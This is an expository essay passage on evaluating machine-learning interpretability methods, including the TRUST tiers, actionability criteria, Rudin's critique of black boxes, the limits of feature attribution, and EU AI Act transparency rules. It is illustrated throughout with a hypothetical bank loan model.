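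Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it helps. The claim "This could inform safety research" is low on both. The proposal "Remove place of birth and retrain" is concrete but unvalidated until someone does it and measures the result. A 2025 robotics study by Agia and others is high on both. They estimated how much each training demonstration had helped or harmed a robot's performance, then dropped the harmful ones and matched or beat the best earlier results with only 33% of the data.

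The criteria depend on what kind of decision the finding is meant to inform. For changes to a model, the central rule, which AxBench followed, is to compare the method with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose switching off part of the loan network removes 90% of the effect of birthplace and lowers accuracy by two points, while retraining without that input removes all of the effect and lowers accuracy by one point. Switching off part of the network then has no advantage over retraining, even if the engineers chose the right part. Orgad and colleagues also want evidence that intervening on the identified parts has the predicted effect, that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and that the finding holds for other versions of the model.

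For decisions about using a model, explanations must improve people's accuracy, speed or reliance, and testing this usually requires experiments with people. The explanations must also be understandable and stay much the same when the input barely changes. For policy, a method succeeds if it lets regulators or safety teams do something useful with fewer drawbacks than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. The policy criterion is the vaguest, and Orgad and colleagues concede that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

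Suppose an auditor finds no fault in the loan model, and the bank releases it on schedule. Under the definition, the audit seems not to count because it changed no decision, even though the bank would have delayed the release if the auditor had found a fault. The bank could avoid this problem by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result.

### Three criteria from 2019

Sanchez and Yu built their framework on earlier work that Yu co-wrote. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (not the survey or the tutorial of the same name), proposed three criteria for an interpretation:

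- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

An interpretation can meet one criterion and fail another. If a loan model predicts defaults badly, even a perfect description of it reveals little about who defaults. A perfect description of a good model may still be useless to an applicant if it consists of 12,601 parameters. Murdoch and colleagues add that nobody should interpret a part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. They also say that an interpretation of a weak model can be useful, but researchers then especially need to check it against outside evidence, such as a new experiment.

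Other fields have adopted these criteria. For example, *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* applies them to identifying which patients benefit from a treatment.

### The five tiers of TRUST

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu make the 2019 criteria the lowest tier of a framework called TRUST, an acronym of its tiers' names. The higher tiers call for evidence that is more independent of the people who developed the method.

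| Tier | Evidence required | What this might mean for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, including for important subgroups, and the interpretation is accurate and relevant | The model works for self-employed applicants, and its explanations match what it does |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts review the interpretations under conditions that limit wishful thinking | Credit specialists rate real and random explanations without knowing which are which |
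| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Similar cases get similar interpretations, and different groups understand them the same way | Two nearly identical applicants get the same reasons |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks and recovers known answers in controlled tests | The method works on other lenders' data and finds planted faults |
| 5. Targeted prospective validation | The interpretation leads to a new experiment or intervention, which succeeds | The bank changes its lending in a trial, and the results improve |

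Tier 2 deals with people's ability to find a reason for almost any pattern, a problem that the data scientists in Kaur's study ran into. Specialists who see only the method's best results may approve all of them. If they see those results mixed with random ones and rate both equally plausible, their approval is not evidence for the method.

### Iterative random forests

Sanchez and Yu's model case is a method for finding inputs that matter in combination. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) developed it in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* for use in biology, where genes and proteins often act together.

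A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees on slightly different samples of the data and combines their predictions. It often predicts well, but hundreds of trees are too many for a person to interpret. An iterative random forest trains several forests in a row. It gives inputs that were important in one forest a higher chance of being considered in the next, so the trees increasingly rely on a consistent set of inputs.

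The method then looks for inputs that often appear together on the trees' decision paths. If the bank applied it to refused applicants, one path might use missed payments, credit use and length of credit history, and another might use missed payments, credit use and recent enquiries, so the overlap would be missed payments and credit use. When the method takes the overlap of five randomly chosen paths, a combination that lies on 80% of all paths has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being in it, compared with 0.03% for a combination on 20% of paths. By repeating this many times, the method finds common combinations without checking every possible one.

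Finally, it repeats the search on $B$ resampled versions of the data and gives each combination $S$ a stability score:

$$\text{sta}(S) = \frac{\text{number of resampled data sets in which } S \text{ appears}}{B}$$

A combination that turns up in 21 of 30 resampled data sets scores 0.7.

### The evidence from biology

Basu and his co-authors tried the method on RNA splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. The model predicted which of 23,823 gene segments human cells keep, and the researchers tested it on half of them. They used a precision-recall score, which measures how well a model finds the true cases without raising many false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. Sanchez and Yu report that the score rose from 0.44 with an ordinary random forest to 0.51 with the iterative version.

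On a second task, predicting which stretches of fruit-fly DNA switch genes on, the score stayed at 0.5 however often the method reweighted the inputs. But the reweighting changed the interpretations. The iterative version found nine stable three-way combinations, while the ordinary forest found none. Other researchers had already reported physical interactions between the proteins in 80% of the 20 most stable pairs.

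The later heart study, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), used scans and genetic data from 29,661 people to look for pairs of genes that jointly affect the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. It first cut about 15 million genetic variants down to 1,405, which still form about 461 million groups of three and 160 billion groups of four. Sanchez and Yu put the number of candidate interactions at more than a billion, far too many for experts to review. The method instead gave the biologists a short ranked list. According to Sanchez and Yu, the biologists reviewed it blind, with middle-ranked and random interactions mixed in as negative controls, though the paper does not report how they rated the controls.

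The model could tell people with high heart mass from people with low heart mass only 55% of the time, slightly better than the other algorithms but close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 2019 criteria call for outside validation when a model is this weak, and Wang and colleagues provided it by silencing the suggested genes in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. In healthy cells, silencing *IGF1R* shrank the median cell by 6.6% and silencing *CCDC141* had no effect, but silencing both shrank it by 9.3%, so the genes seem to interact. The result for diseased cells is less clear. The separate reductions were 5.3% and 3.2%, which add up to exactly the 8.5% reduction from silencing both genes, although the researchers' statistical test still indicated an interaction.

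Sanchez and Yu count four of the five suggested genes and gene pairs as confirmed. That is impressive for a search this large, but with only five tested, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 99%. The researchers also could not repeat the genetic analysis in a second population, because no other large data set combined heart scans with genetic data.

The evidence for the different tiers comes from different studies. The clear gain in prediction came from the splicing study, while the new experiments came from the heart study, whose model barely predicted better than chance. Sanchez and Yu also count the fruit-fly pairs towards tier 5, which is supposed to require new tests, but other researchers had already published those results.

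### Where other methods fall short

Sanchez and Yu also grade three methods that involve language models, though more briefly. They rate a method's evidence on each tier as robust, partial or unaddressed.

| Method | Tiers graded robust | Tiers graded partial | Tiers left unaddressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative random forests | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | None |
| CD-T | None | 1 to 4 | 5 |
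| SPEX | None | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| GCT | 5 | 1 to 4 | None |

CD-T finds the internal components of a language model that contribute most to an output. Researchers applied it to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, then identified the words those components focused on. Urologists found these words medically relevant and helpful for telling better models from worse ones. But the components describe how information flows through the network rather than give a clinical reason, and nobody has shown that doctors can reliably translate one into the other. The method gets no credit on tier 5 because its output led to no new action or safeguard.

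SPEX hides different groups of words from a language model to find words that matter in combination. Researchers used it on questions that require facts from several documents, to see whether the model combined them. It was about 20% more faithful than methods that score each word separately. Its output was hard to check because human annotators had marked the supporting facts as a simple list of words, while SPEX produces logical combinations, which even researchers find hard to interpret. Sanchez and Yu therefore consider tier 3 unaddressed. They consider tier 5 unaddressed too, because they find that SPEX does not lead to any action that would improve the model's reasoning. They write that SPEX falls short on tier 4, but give it partial credit in their table.

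Generative causal testing (GCT) explains models that predict brain activity from language. It finds the phrases that should most excite a small region of the brain, and a language model summarises them as a hypothesis, for example that the region responds to body parts. The language model then writes a story to activate that region, and researchers use a brain scanner to check whether it does. GCT has a robust grade on tier 5 because of this test, though success rates varied and were generally below 80%. It scores lower on tier 1 because the language model's summary may oversimplify the phrases or invent a theme.

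GCT's grades also show that a method can do well on the highest tier with only partial evidence on all the others. A bank choosing between CD-T and GCT would have to decide which tiers matter for its purpose. TRUST doesn't set thresholds for the grades, so two reviewers could grade the same evidence differently.

Yu helped develop all four methods, including the model case, and Stanford Medicine (2026) names her as a co-corresponding author of the heart study. Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that developing iterative random forests inspired the principles of TRUST, so the method's good results are unsurprising. They did not give it full marks on two of the five grades, partly because three biological studies are far fewer than the dozens of tasks that tier 4 calls for. Still, its results show that a method can meet most of the requirements, but they don't show that independent reviewers would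 rank methods in the same order.

Further work gives the method some support. *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests* (Behr, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods of this type can recover true interactions under a simplified model of biology, but Yu co-authored that paper too. In *A High-Performance Computing Implementation of Iterative Random Forest*, Cliff, Romero and colleagues (2019) at the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory rebuilt the method to map relationships among 40,000 or more genes. This shows that outsiders find the method useful, though they did not grade it against the five tiers.

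### A checklist for research papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers cannot test a method properly until they have said what it is for, and they describe four connected challenges.

The first step is to define what an explanation should achieve. Researchers then have to specify which properties it needs, because faithfulness to the model is rarely enough. Telling a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they were ten years older may be faithful, but the applicant cannot act on it. A heatmap may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping the radiologist decide what to do about it.

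Researchers can evaluate an interpretability method by proving that it has a property, measuring the property automatically, or testing whether the method helps people with a task. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers treat these as separate activities, so nobody knows whether a better automatic score means a more useful explanation. In their survey of 34 users, only 12 had used a quantitative measure of correctness and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked correctness at all, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

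For explanations to be useful in practice, researchers should say who can act on them and what those people are allowed to change. For example, a loan officer may spot a bad rule in a model but have no authority to retrain it, so the bank needs a way to send the officer's objection to an engineer who can.

Their checklist turns these challenges into five requirements for a paper:

| Requirement | Common pitfall |
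| --- | --- |
| A precise definition of the goal | A circular or undefined goal |
| Claims that an experiment could refute | Claims treated as true by assumption |
| A faithfulness test that fits the goal | A picture offered as proof |
| A specific real-world use | A vague claim such as "helps trust" |
| A test with users in the intended setting | Artificial scores only |

Counterfactual explanations meet the first requirement because their goal is precise. Research that extracts "human-understandable concepts" often does not, because nobody has defined what a concept is. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five requirements. Unlike Orgad and colleagues, they do not require a comparison with ordinary alternatives, so a paper could meet every requirement with a method that works no better than a simple table of errors.

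### Checking a score against a real task

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers use a human task to find which automatic scores predict success at it, then use those scores to screen further methods.

The bank could plant a fault in copies of its loan model and have groups of engineers look for it, each using a different explanation method. It could also rank the methods on two automatic scores, one for how fast the model's output changes when the engineers remove the inputs that a method identifies as important, and one for how stable the method's explanations are.

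| Method | Engineers who found the fault | Rank on the removal score | Rank on stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| B | 55% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the methods by stability gives the same order as the engineers' results. The removal score puts method C first, though method C helped only 30% of the engineers. The bank might therefore use stability to screen new methods for this task.

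Four methods are too few to show whether a score is related to the task. An unrelated score would match the engineers' order by chance one time in 24. If the bank tried ten unrelated scores, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 35%. Even a well-tested score might fail for a different task, such as explaining refusals to applicants, or once developers start designing methods to score well on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept part of this, since they present such scores as a complement to tests with people, not a replacement.

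### One finding, three standards

Suppose a method reveals that the loan model adds 0.2 to the risk score of anyone who has both a credit history shorter than two years and at least four recent credit enquiries. Neither fact alone has much effect on the score. The engineers suspect that this unfairly affects recent immigrants, who often have short histories and apply to several lenders. They propose sending these applications to a loan officer instead of refusing them automatically.

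Orgad and colleagues would consider the proposal concrete, but they would require the bank to show that it leads to better decisions and that ordinary methods would not have done as well. The 23 inputs form only 253 pairs, so an engineer could compare predicted and actual defaults for every pair in an afternoon. Under TRUST, the finding would be one piece of evidence about the method that produced it. Sanchez and Yu would ask whether the finding survives resampling, whether specialists can tell it from random combinations, and whether a trial confirms it. Moshkovitz and colleagues would want the engineers to state a claim that could be proved false, for example that raising enquiries from one to four adds at least 0.15 to the score when the history is short and less than 0.05 otherwise. The engineers could check this by running the model, then test whether loan officers make better decisions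 when they know about the pattern.

| What happens next | Orgad and colleagues | Sanchez and Yu | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The simple comparison of pairs reveals the same pattern | Little or no gain over ordinary methods | No effect on the grades | No effect on the checklist |
| The engineers confirm the pattern, but the bank changes nothing | Not actionable | Supports tier 1 but not tier 5 | No demonstrated use |
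| The pattern vanishes when the engineers retrain on resampled data | Does not generalise | Fails the stability requirement | Matters if stability was part of the stated goal |

The hardest case is a trial in which the bank lends to 200 of these applicants and they repay as reliably as everyone else. In that case the model relies on a pattern that doesn't hold in the world. In the heart study, a result like this would have counted against the method, because the biologists were using the model only to learn about genes. For the bank, it would be especially valuable, because the method would have exposed a fault that turns away good customers. Sanchez and Yu allow for this by defining success according to the system's purpose. But a bank that copied the biologists' version of tier 5, and kept only methods whose patterns held up in the world, would discard the ones best at finding its model's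 mistakes.

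## The case against a single framework

The three sets of tests can give different results for the same finding about a loan model. Some researchers would expect this, because they doubt that a single framework could suit every model, user and purpose.

### Several ideas under one name

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Researchers wanted it for at least five reasons: to trust a model, discover causes, cope with new conditions, inform decision-makers and check for unfairness. A method can serve one of these aims without serving the others. For instance, showing a loan officer similar past cases may be informative, but it reveals little about how the model works.

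Lipton also found three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has a plain meaning. Its training is transparent if people understand the algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution.

The same models can rank differently depending on which meaning is used. A list of 400 rules in plain English is decomposable, but no loan officer could work through it for each applicant. A formula with three inputs is quick to calculate, but if each input is a statistical blend of dozens of account records, the officer won't know what the inputs mean. Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, because linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy.

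Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, applies a similar argument to organisations. Engineers want explanations that help them control and improve a system they keep changing. People who work with the system want to know how it will behave in future, and policymakers want the people it affects to keep some say over decisions. These aims can conflict. If the bank's engineers retrain the loan model every month, the advice a refused applicant got in March may be wrong by May.

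Newman blames much of the failure of explanations in practice on differences in what people need from them, and finds that engineers' needs usually take priority. Achieving one aim, such as understanding, also doesn't guarantee another, such as trust. When students in England learned that a simple algorithm had used their schools' past results to set their grades, they understood how it worked and protested against it.

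Lipton and Newman both still accept some shared rules. Lipton says that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first define the term, a rule that would apply in every field. Newman recommends standardised metrics, as long as evaluations take account of the context. Their arguments count more against a universal definition than against a common way of working.

### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

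Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has a more radical objection. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should not explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions at all, because they could usually build interpretable ones. If she is right, a framework for explaining opaque models would make a bad practice seem legitimate.

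She argues in part that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

A model can closely imitate another model's predictions while relying on different variables, so it can mislead people about how the original works. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, a proprietary tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce predictions that COMPAS made without it.

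She also disputes that accuracy requires opaque models when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

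Rudin draws a similar example from credit scoring. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a keynote she gave in April, describes a competition in which entrants had to build black-box models from FICO credit data and then explain them. Her team matched the black boxes' accuracy with simple models, including a scoring system that fitted on one slide.

Rudin attributes such results to noise. Applicants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict every default, and many quite different models do about equally well. Suppose a simple and a complex model disagree about 100 of 1,000 test applicants, and the complex one is right about 55 of them. It is one percentage point more accurate, but 100 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so the bank would have little reason to prefer the complex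 model.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad, because it holds only for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects that the smallest useful change differs from one applicant to another and may depend on facts outside the database. That makes the explanation less useful, but it can still be faithful to the model.

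*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that most companies lack the expertise to build custom interpretable models, so they must often choose between a basic decision tree that predicts too poorly and an opaque off-the-shelf model. It also argues that some supposedly interpretable models are only partly so. For example, a network may produce a readable program, such as "filter these items, then find the largest number", but carry out each step with another opaque network. The competition result weakens the first argument for credit scoring, where a bank could hire the expertise. The second argument still applies to models that handle text or images.

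### How far this reaches with language models

Rudin does not claim to have an interpretable replacement for a language model. In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for them. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for such models.

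Researchers are trying to change this, in work such as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). One approach forces a model to base its output on a set of predefined concepts. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, this often reduces accuracy because the concepts may leave out useful information.

Rudin's advice depends on the stakes. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check and correct the output, such as the outline of an organ on a scan. But in HealthExec's *Prominent tech scholar*, she sees no reason to trust ChatGPT with high-stakes medical decisions, because its wrong answers can sound confident.

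Rudin's proposed law is narrower than her advice. It would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A bank would have to replace a neural network it uses for loan decisions if a short scoring system matched it. The ban would not cover an AI agent that places trades, because no interpretable model does the same job, though she would presumably advise against letting the agent trade unsupervised.

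So her objection is strong for loan models but much weaker for language models, where refusing to study them would leave users with less information. Studying a black box can also help people replace it. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team found that an opaque model for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They then built a much simpler model around that sign, and it performed nearly as well.

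### What a feature attribution cannot reveal

Some limits are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. The result applies when three things are true:

- The method is complete (its shares add up to the gap from a reference score) and linear (the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions). SHAP meets both conditions.
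- The model is flexible enough for its score to rise and fall several times as an input changes, as a neural network's can.
- The question is about how the model behaves within some fixed distance of the applicant, while the reference cases lie further away.

Two small models show the problem. Both score applicants only on the percentage of available credit they use, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The applicant uses 60%, and the reference applicant uses 40%.

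| Credit use | Score from model A | Score from model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (reference) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 60% (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SHAP gives credit use a share of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in both models. But under model A, the applicant should cut their credit use to 50%. Under model B, that cut would raise their score, and they would get the loan by using more credit. The attribution depends only on the scores at 40% and 60%, so it doesn't show how the score changes just above or below 60%.

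Now suppose an engineer sees only the 0.20 and must say whether cutting credit use to 50% would help. Any rule the engineer follows must treat the two models alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about model A with probability $p$ (its sensitivity) and right about model B with probability $1-p$ (its specificity):

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} = p + (1-p) = 1$$

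Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a total above 1 across all the models that meet the conditions. Tossing a coin already gives a total of 1. This limit affects advice to refused applicants and attempts to find out whether a model relies on a coincidental pattern.

The theorem is about the worst case. The network a bank trains may be much smoother than model B, and SHAP may then give the right direction most of the time, but the bank can't learn this from the SHAP values. The problem doesn't arise in a linear model, because an input has the same effect everywhere. A gradient also correctly measures the effect of a tiny change. And 0.20 is still correct as a measure of how much riskier this applicant looks than the reference applicant.

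An easier option for the bank is to run the model at 50% and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs like this answer the question once it is stated precisely. Checking one input takes a handful of runs, but checking combinations of all 23 would take far more.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and several other methods credit inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. For example, recorded income might include a one-off bonus that has no bearing on default. A model that receives the size of the bonus as a second input could subtract it from income. SHAP would then credit the bonus, which correctly reflects how the model works but would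 mislead an analyst who wanted to know what predicts default.

These results rule out a framework that prescribes one attribution method for every question, but not one that requires people to state their question before choosing a method.

### Why one benchmark would not do

Moshkovitz and colleagues want stronger shared foundations but decline to propose a universal benchmark. They argue that a test of usefulness needs real users with a real task, and these vary from field to field. Even faithfulness, which they consider necessary in most cases, may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

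The 34 people in their survey had a wide range of aims and could choose more than one. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, and 18 wanted to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. A benchmark built around the most common aims would do little to test whether a method suits a compliance department.

Averaging scores across several tasks would not solve this. Method A might help 60% of a bank's engineers find a fault but only 20% of refused applicants find a change that would get them the loan, while method B helps 30% of the engineers and 50% of the applicants. Both average 40%, so they would score equally on the benchmark, although the bank should clearly use A for its engineers and B for its applicants.

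This is a good argument against a single ranking, but it is compatible with common rules for testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose some in their checklist. For every evaluation, they ask evaluators to specify the task, the people, the measure of success and the trade-offs.

### A general procedure with local content

Those who want generality can reply that a framework should fix the steps and let each field fill them in. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, give a worked example. They start from a general formula for training an interpretable model:

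$$\text{average error on past cases} + C \times \text{penalty for being hard to interpret}$$

Training picks, from a permitted family, the model with the smallest total of prediction error and weighted interpretability penalty, subject to constraints. The weight, $C$, sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for interpretability. The general version leaves the penalty and the constraints for experts in each industry to define, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets every requirement they set.

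Laub and colleagues chose six requirements for insurance pricing models. A model must show exactly how each input affects the price, show how inputs interact, rank the inputs by importance and use only the important ones. Its prices must also change smoothly and in the expected direction, so that a worse claims record never makes insurance cheaper.

The model gives each input, or pair of inputs, its own small network or grid of values and adds up the results, so an actuary can plot every effect as a curve or a heatmap. The model's structure enforces the expected directions of effects, which a penalty would only encourage. Smoothness does rely on a penalty, which measures how sharply a curve bends. If the predicted cost for drivers aged 30, 31 and 32 is 500, 520 and 540, the penalty is zero. If it is 500, 520 and 600, the penalty is |600 − 2 × 520 + 500| = 60, before weighting. On artificial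 and real insurance data, the model predicted better than the alternatives in most comparisons.

A bank could use the same formula with different requirements. It might insist that missed payments never improve a score, but not require smoothness if its lending policy has sharp cut-offs.

This reply largely answers Lipton's objection, since each field has to settle on its own definition before making any claims. It handles conflicts inside one organisation less well. Actuaries may want a curve for every input, while a customer wants one sentence about why the premium went up, and the formula doesn't determine whose requirements count.

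It also meets Rudin's objection for tabular data, because the resulting model is interpretable by design. Laub and colleagues adapted the formula from work by Rudin and others. Rudin holds that "there cannot be an all-purpose definition" of interpretability, but she evidently accepts a general way of writing local definitions. Any industry could also follow her milder proposal for regulation, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The reply is much less useful for language models, since nobody yet knows which constraints to put in the formula.

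A procedure can let people avoid the mathematical limits, though it cannot remove them. People using the insurance model can see its effects directly, so they don't have to infer them from SHAP values. A company that keeps an opaque model could instead require its engineers to answer questions about nearby cases by running the model.

The demand for task-specific tests is harder to satisfy. A general procedure can require such tests, but evidence that a method helps actuaries would still be weak evidence that it helps loan officers, so each industry would have to pay for its own trials. Laub and colleagues drew their six requirements from the literature and from the pricing models that actuaries already consider interpretable. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not show that a model meeting the requirements helps anyone set fairer prices or spot a mistake.

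Leaving the content to each field also makes it possible to set requirements that are too weak. A lender could require only that a model have no more than five inputs, and a model that used place of birth as one of them would then count as interpretable.

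## What a framework for industry would have to provide

A framework would need minimum requirements that no company could drop, so that a lender could not set itself worthless ones. The failures in companies and experiments suggest seven entries that a company would fill in for every explanation it relies on.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stated question, audience and decision | SHAP and LIME gave different main reasons for one refusal | Two engineers read the statement separately and compute the same thing |
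| A rule for choosing a method, given the model and the access available | Over half of surveyed users chose a method partly for convenience | Two teams apply the rule to one case and choose the same method |
| A test of faithfulness | The ranking of wafer heatmaps reversed when researchers deleted pixels differently | Engineers change what the explanation names, and also plant known faults |
| A comparison with simpler alternatives | Explanations made no significant difference across pooled experiments | A trial includes people with no explanation and people with a simple tool |
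| Stability across model updates | Monthly retraining can make an applicant's advice wrong | Engineers run a fixed set of cases before and after each update |
| Known cost and running time | Some explanations took too long for a live service | Engineers time the method at peak load |
| Records that an auditor can use | People often generate explanations and then discard them | An outsider reproduces a random sample |

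### The question and the method

A usable entry would contain a question specific enough to compute and state how the answer will be used: "Which single change to the applicant's figures would have brought the score down to 0.50 or less? The applicant will use the answer to decide whether to reapply." "Explain the refusal" is too vague. Before the audit, the bank should also write down what it will do after each possible result, so that even a finding of no fault informs a decision.

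The rule for choosing a method could be a short sequence:

1. If an interpretable model predicts about as well on the company's own data, use that model and read the answer from it.
2. If the question is what would happen in other cases, run the model on those cases.
3. If the question is why a case scored differently from a reference case, use feature attribution and state the reference.
4. If running the model can't settle the question and the company has the weights, examine the internals.
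5. If nothing works, record that no method qualifies, and restrict the model's use or do without the explanation.

The steps are in this order because simple models have matched black boxes on credit data, and engineers can use repeated runs to answer questions that SHAP values cannot. Companies would probably resist the last step most, but without it engineers will always produce some explanation. The company should also set a number for "about as well" before it compares the models.

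### Testing the explanation

If an explanation gives credit use as the main reason for a refusal, engineers can change credit use, rerun the model and compare the effect with that of similar changes to inputs the explanation left out. They can also train a copy of the model on data in which everyone from one postcode defaulted, then check whether the method identifies the postcode. This second test has a known right answer, which the first lacks, but it doesn't use the real model, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. A company needs both tests, and it should decide their details beforehand so that nobody can pick the version that makes the method look best.

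A faithful explanation may still be no more useful than a table of the model's errors, and testing whether it is can require many people. Suppose half the staff who use such a table spot a planted fault, and a company wants to test whether a new method raises this to 60%. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), the company needs about 390 people in each group. If 30% spotted the fault with the table and 60% with the method, about 42 per group would be enough. A small company can therefore confirm only large benefits, and several lenders might have to share a trial to detect smaller ones.

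### Updates, costs and records

To check stability, the bank could run 1,000 past refusals through the old model and the new one. Suppose the new model still refuses 950 of them, but the main reason changes for 190 of those, or 20%. The bank should then rerun the explanation method on the old model with a different random starting point. If the main reason changes about as often, the method is too noisy to use. If it hardly changes, the new model treats these applicants differently, and their explanations ought to change. The bank could protect applicants by keeping the old model available and honouring advice based on it for, say, 60 days.

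Running time varies enormously between methods. An exact SHAP calculation for 23 inputs covers 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million, for each reference applicant, which takes about eight seconds at a million runs a second. Trying ten values of each input, one at a time, takes 230 runs, or a fraction of a millisecond at the same speed. Engineers usually approximate SHAP by sampling, which is faster but adds noise. Staff time may cost more than computing. If loan officers spend three minutes on each explanation and the bank handles 200 applications a day, they spend ten hours a day on explanations.

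For each explanation, the record should contain the model version, the inputs, any reference case, the method's settings, the text shown to the reader and what the reader did next. An auditor could then pick 60 refusals at random and try to reproduce their explanations. If all 60 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the bank's explanations would fail the same test.

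### What European law requires

According to the trade association Leaseurope, the European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" so that deployers, the organisations using the systems, can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The provider, which develops the system, must supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks, human oversight, computing resources, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. A bank that builds its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

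The article does not define "sufficiently". A bank could argue that it complies by telling loan officers what a score of 0.794 means, without explaining how the network produced it. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". It is unclear whether a system with no such ability breaks the rule or whether there is just nothing to describe.

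The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to an explanation. For most kinds of high-risk AI system, including credit scoring, the right covers decisions that are based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right seems to apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

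Article 86 does not specify a method or test for identifying the main elements of a decision. For the applicant with four missed payments and 60% of their credit in use, the bank could name either fact as the main element of the refusal and support its choice with a correct calculation. American lending rules are stricter in one respect, because a lender must give specific principal reasons and cannot just tell applicants that their score was too low. But they also don't specify which calculation identifies the principal reason.

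As of December 2026, neither article helps a refused applicant in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows did not move. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the regulation also postponed. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the draft regulation, officials explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The same reasoning should hold for the final version.

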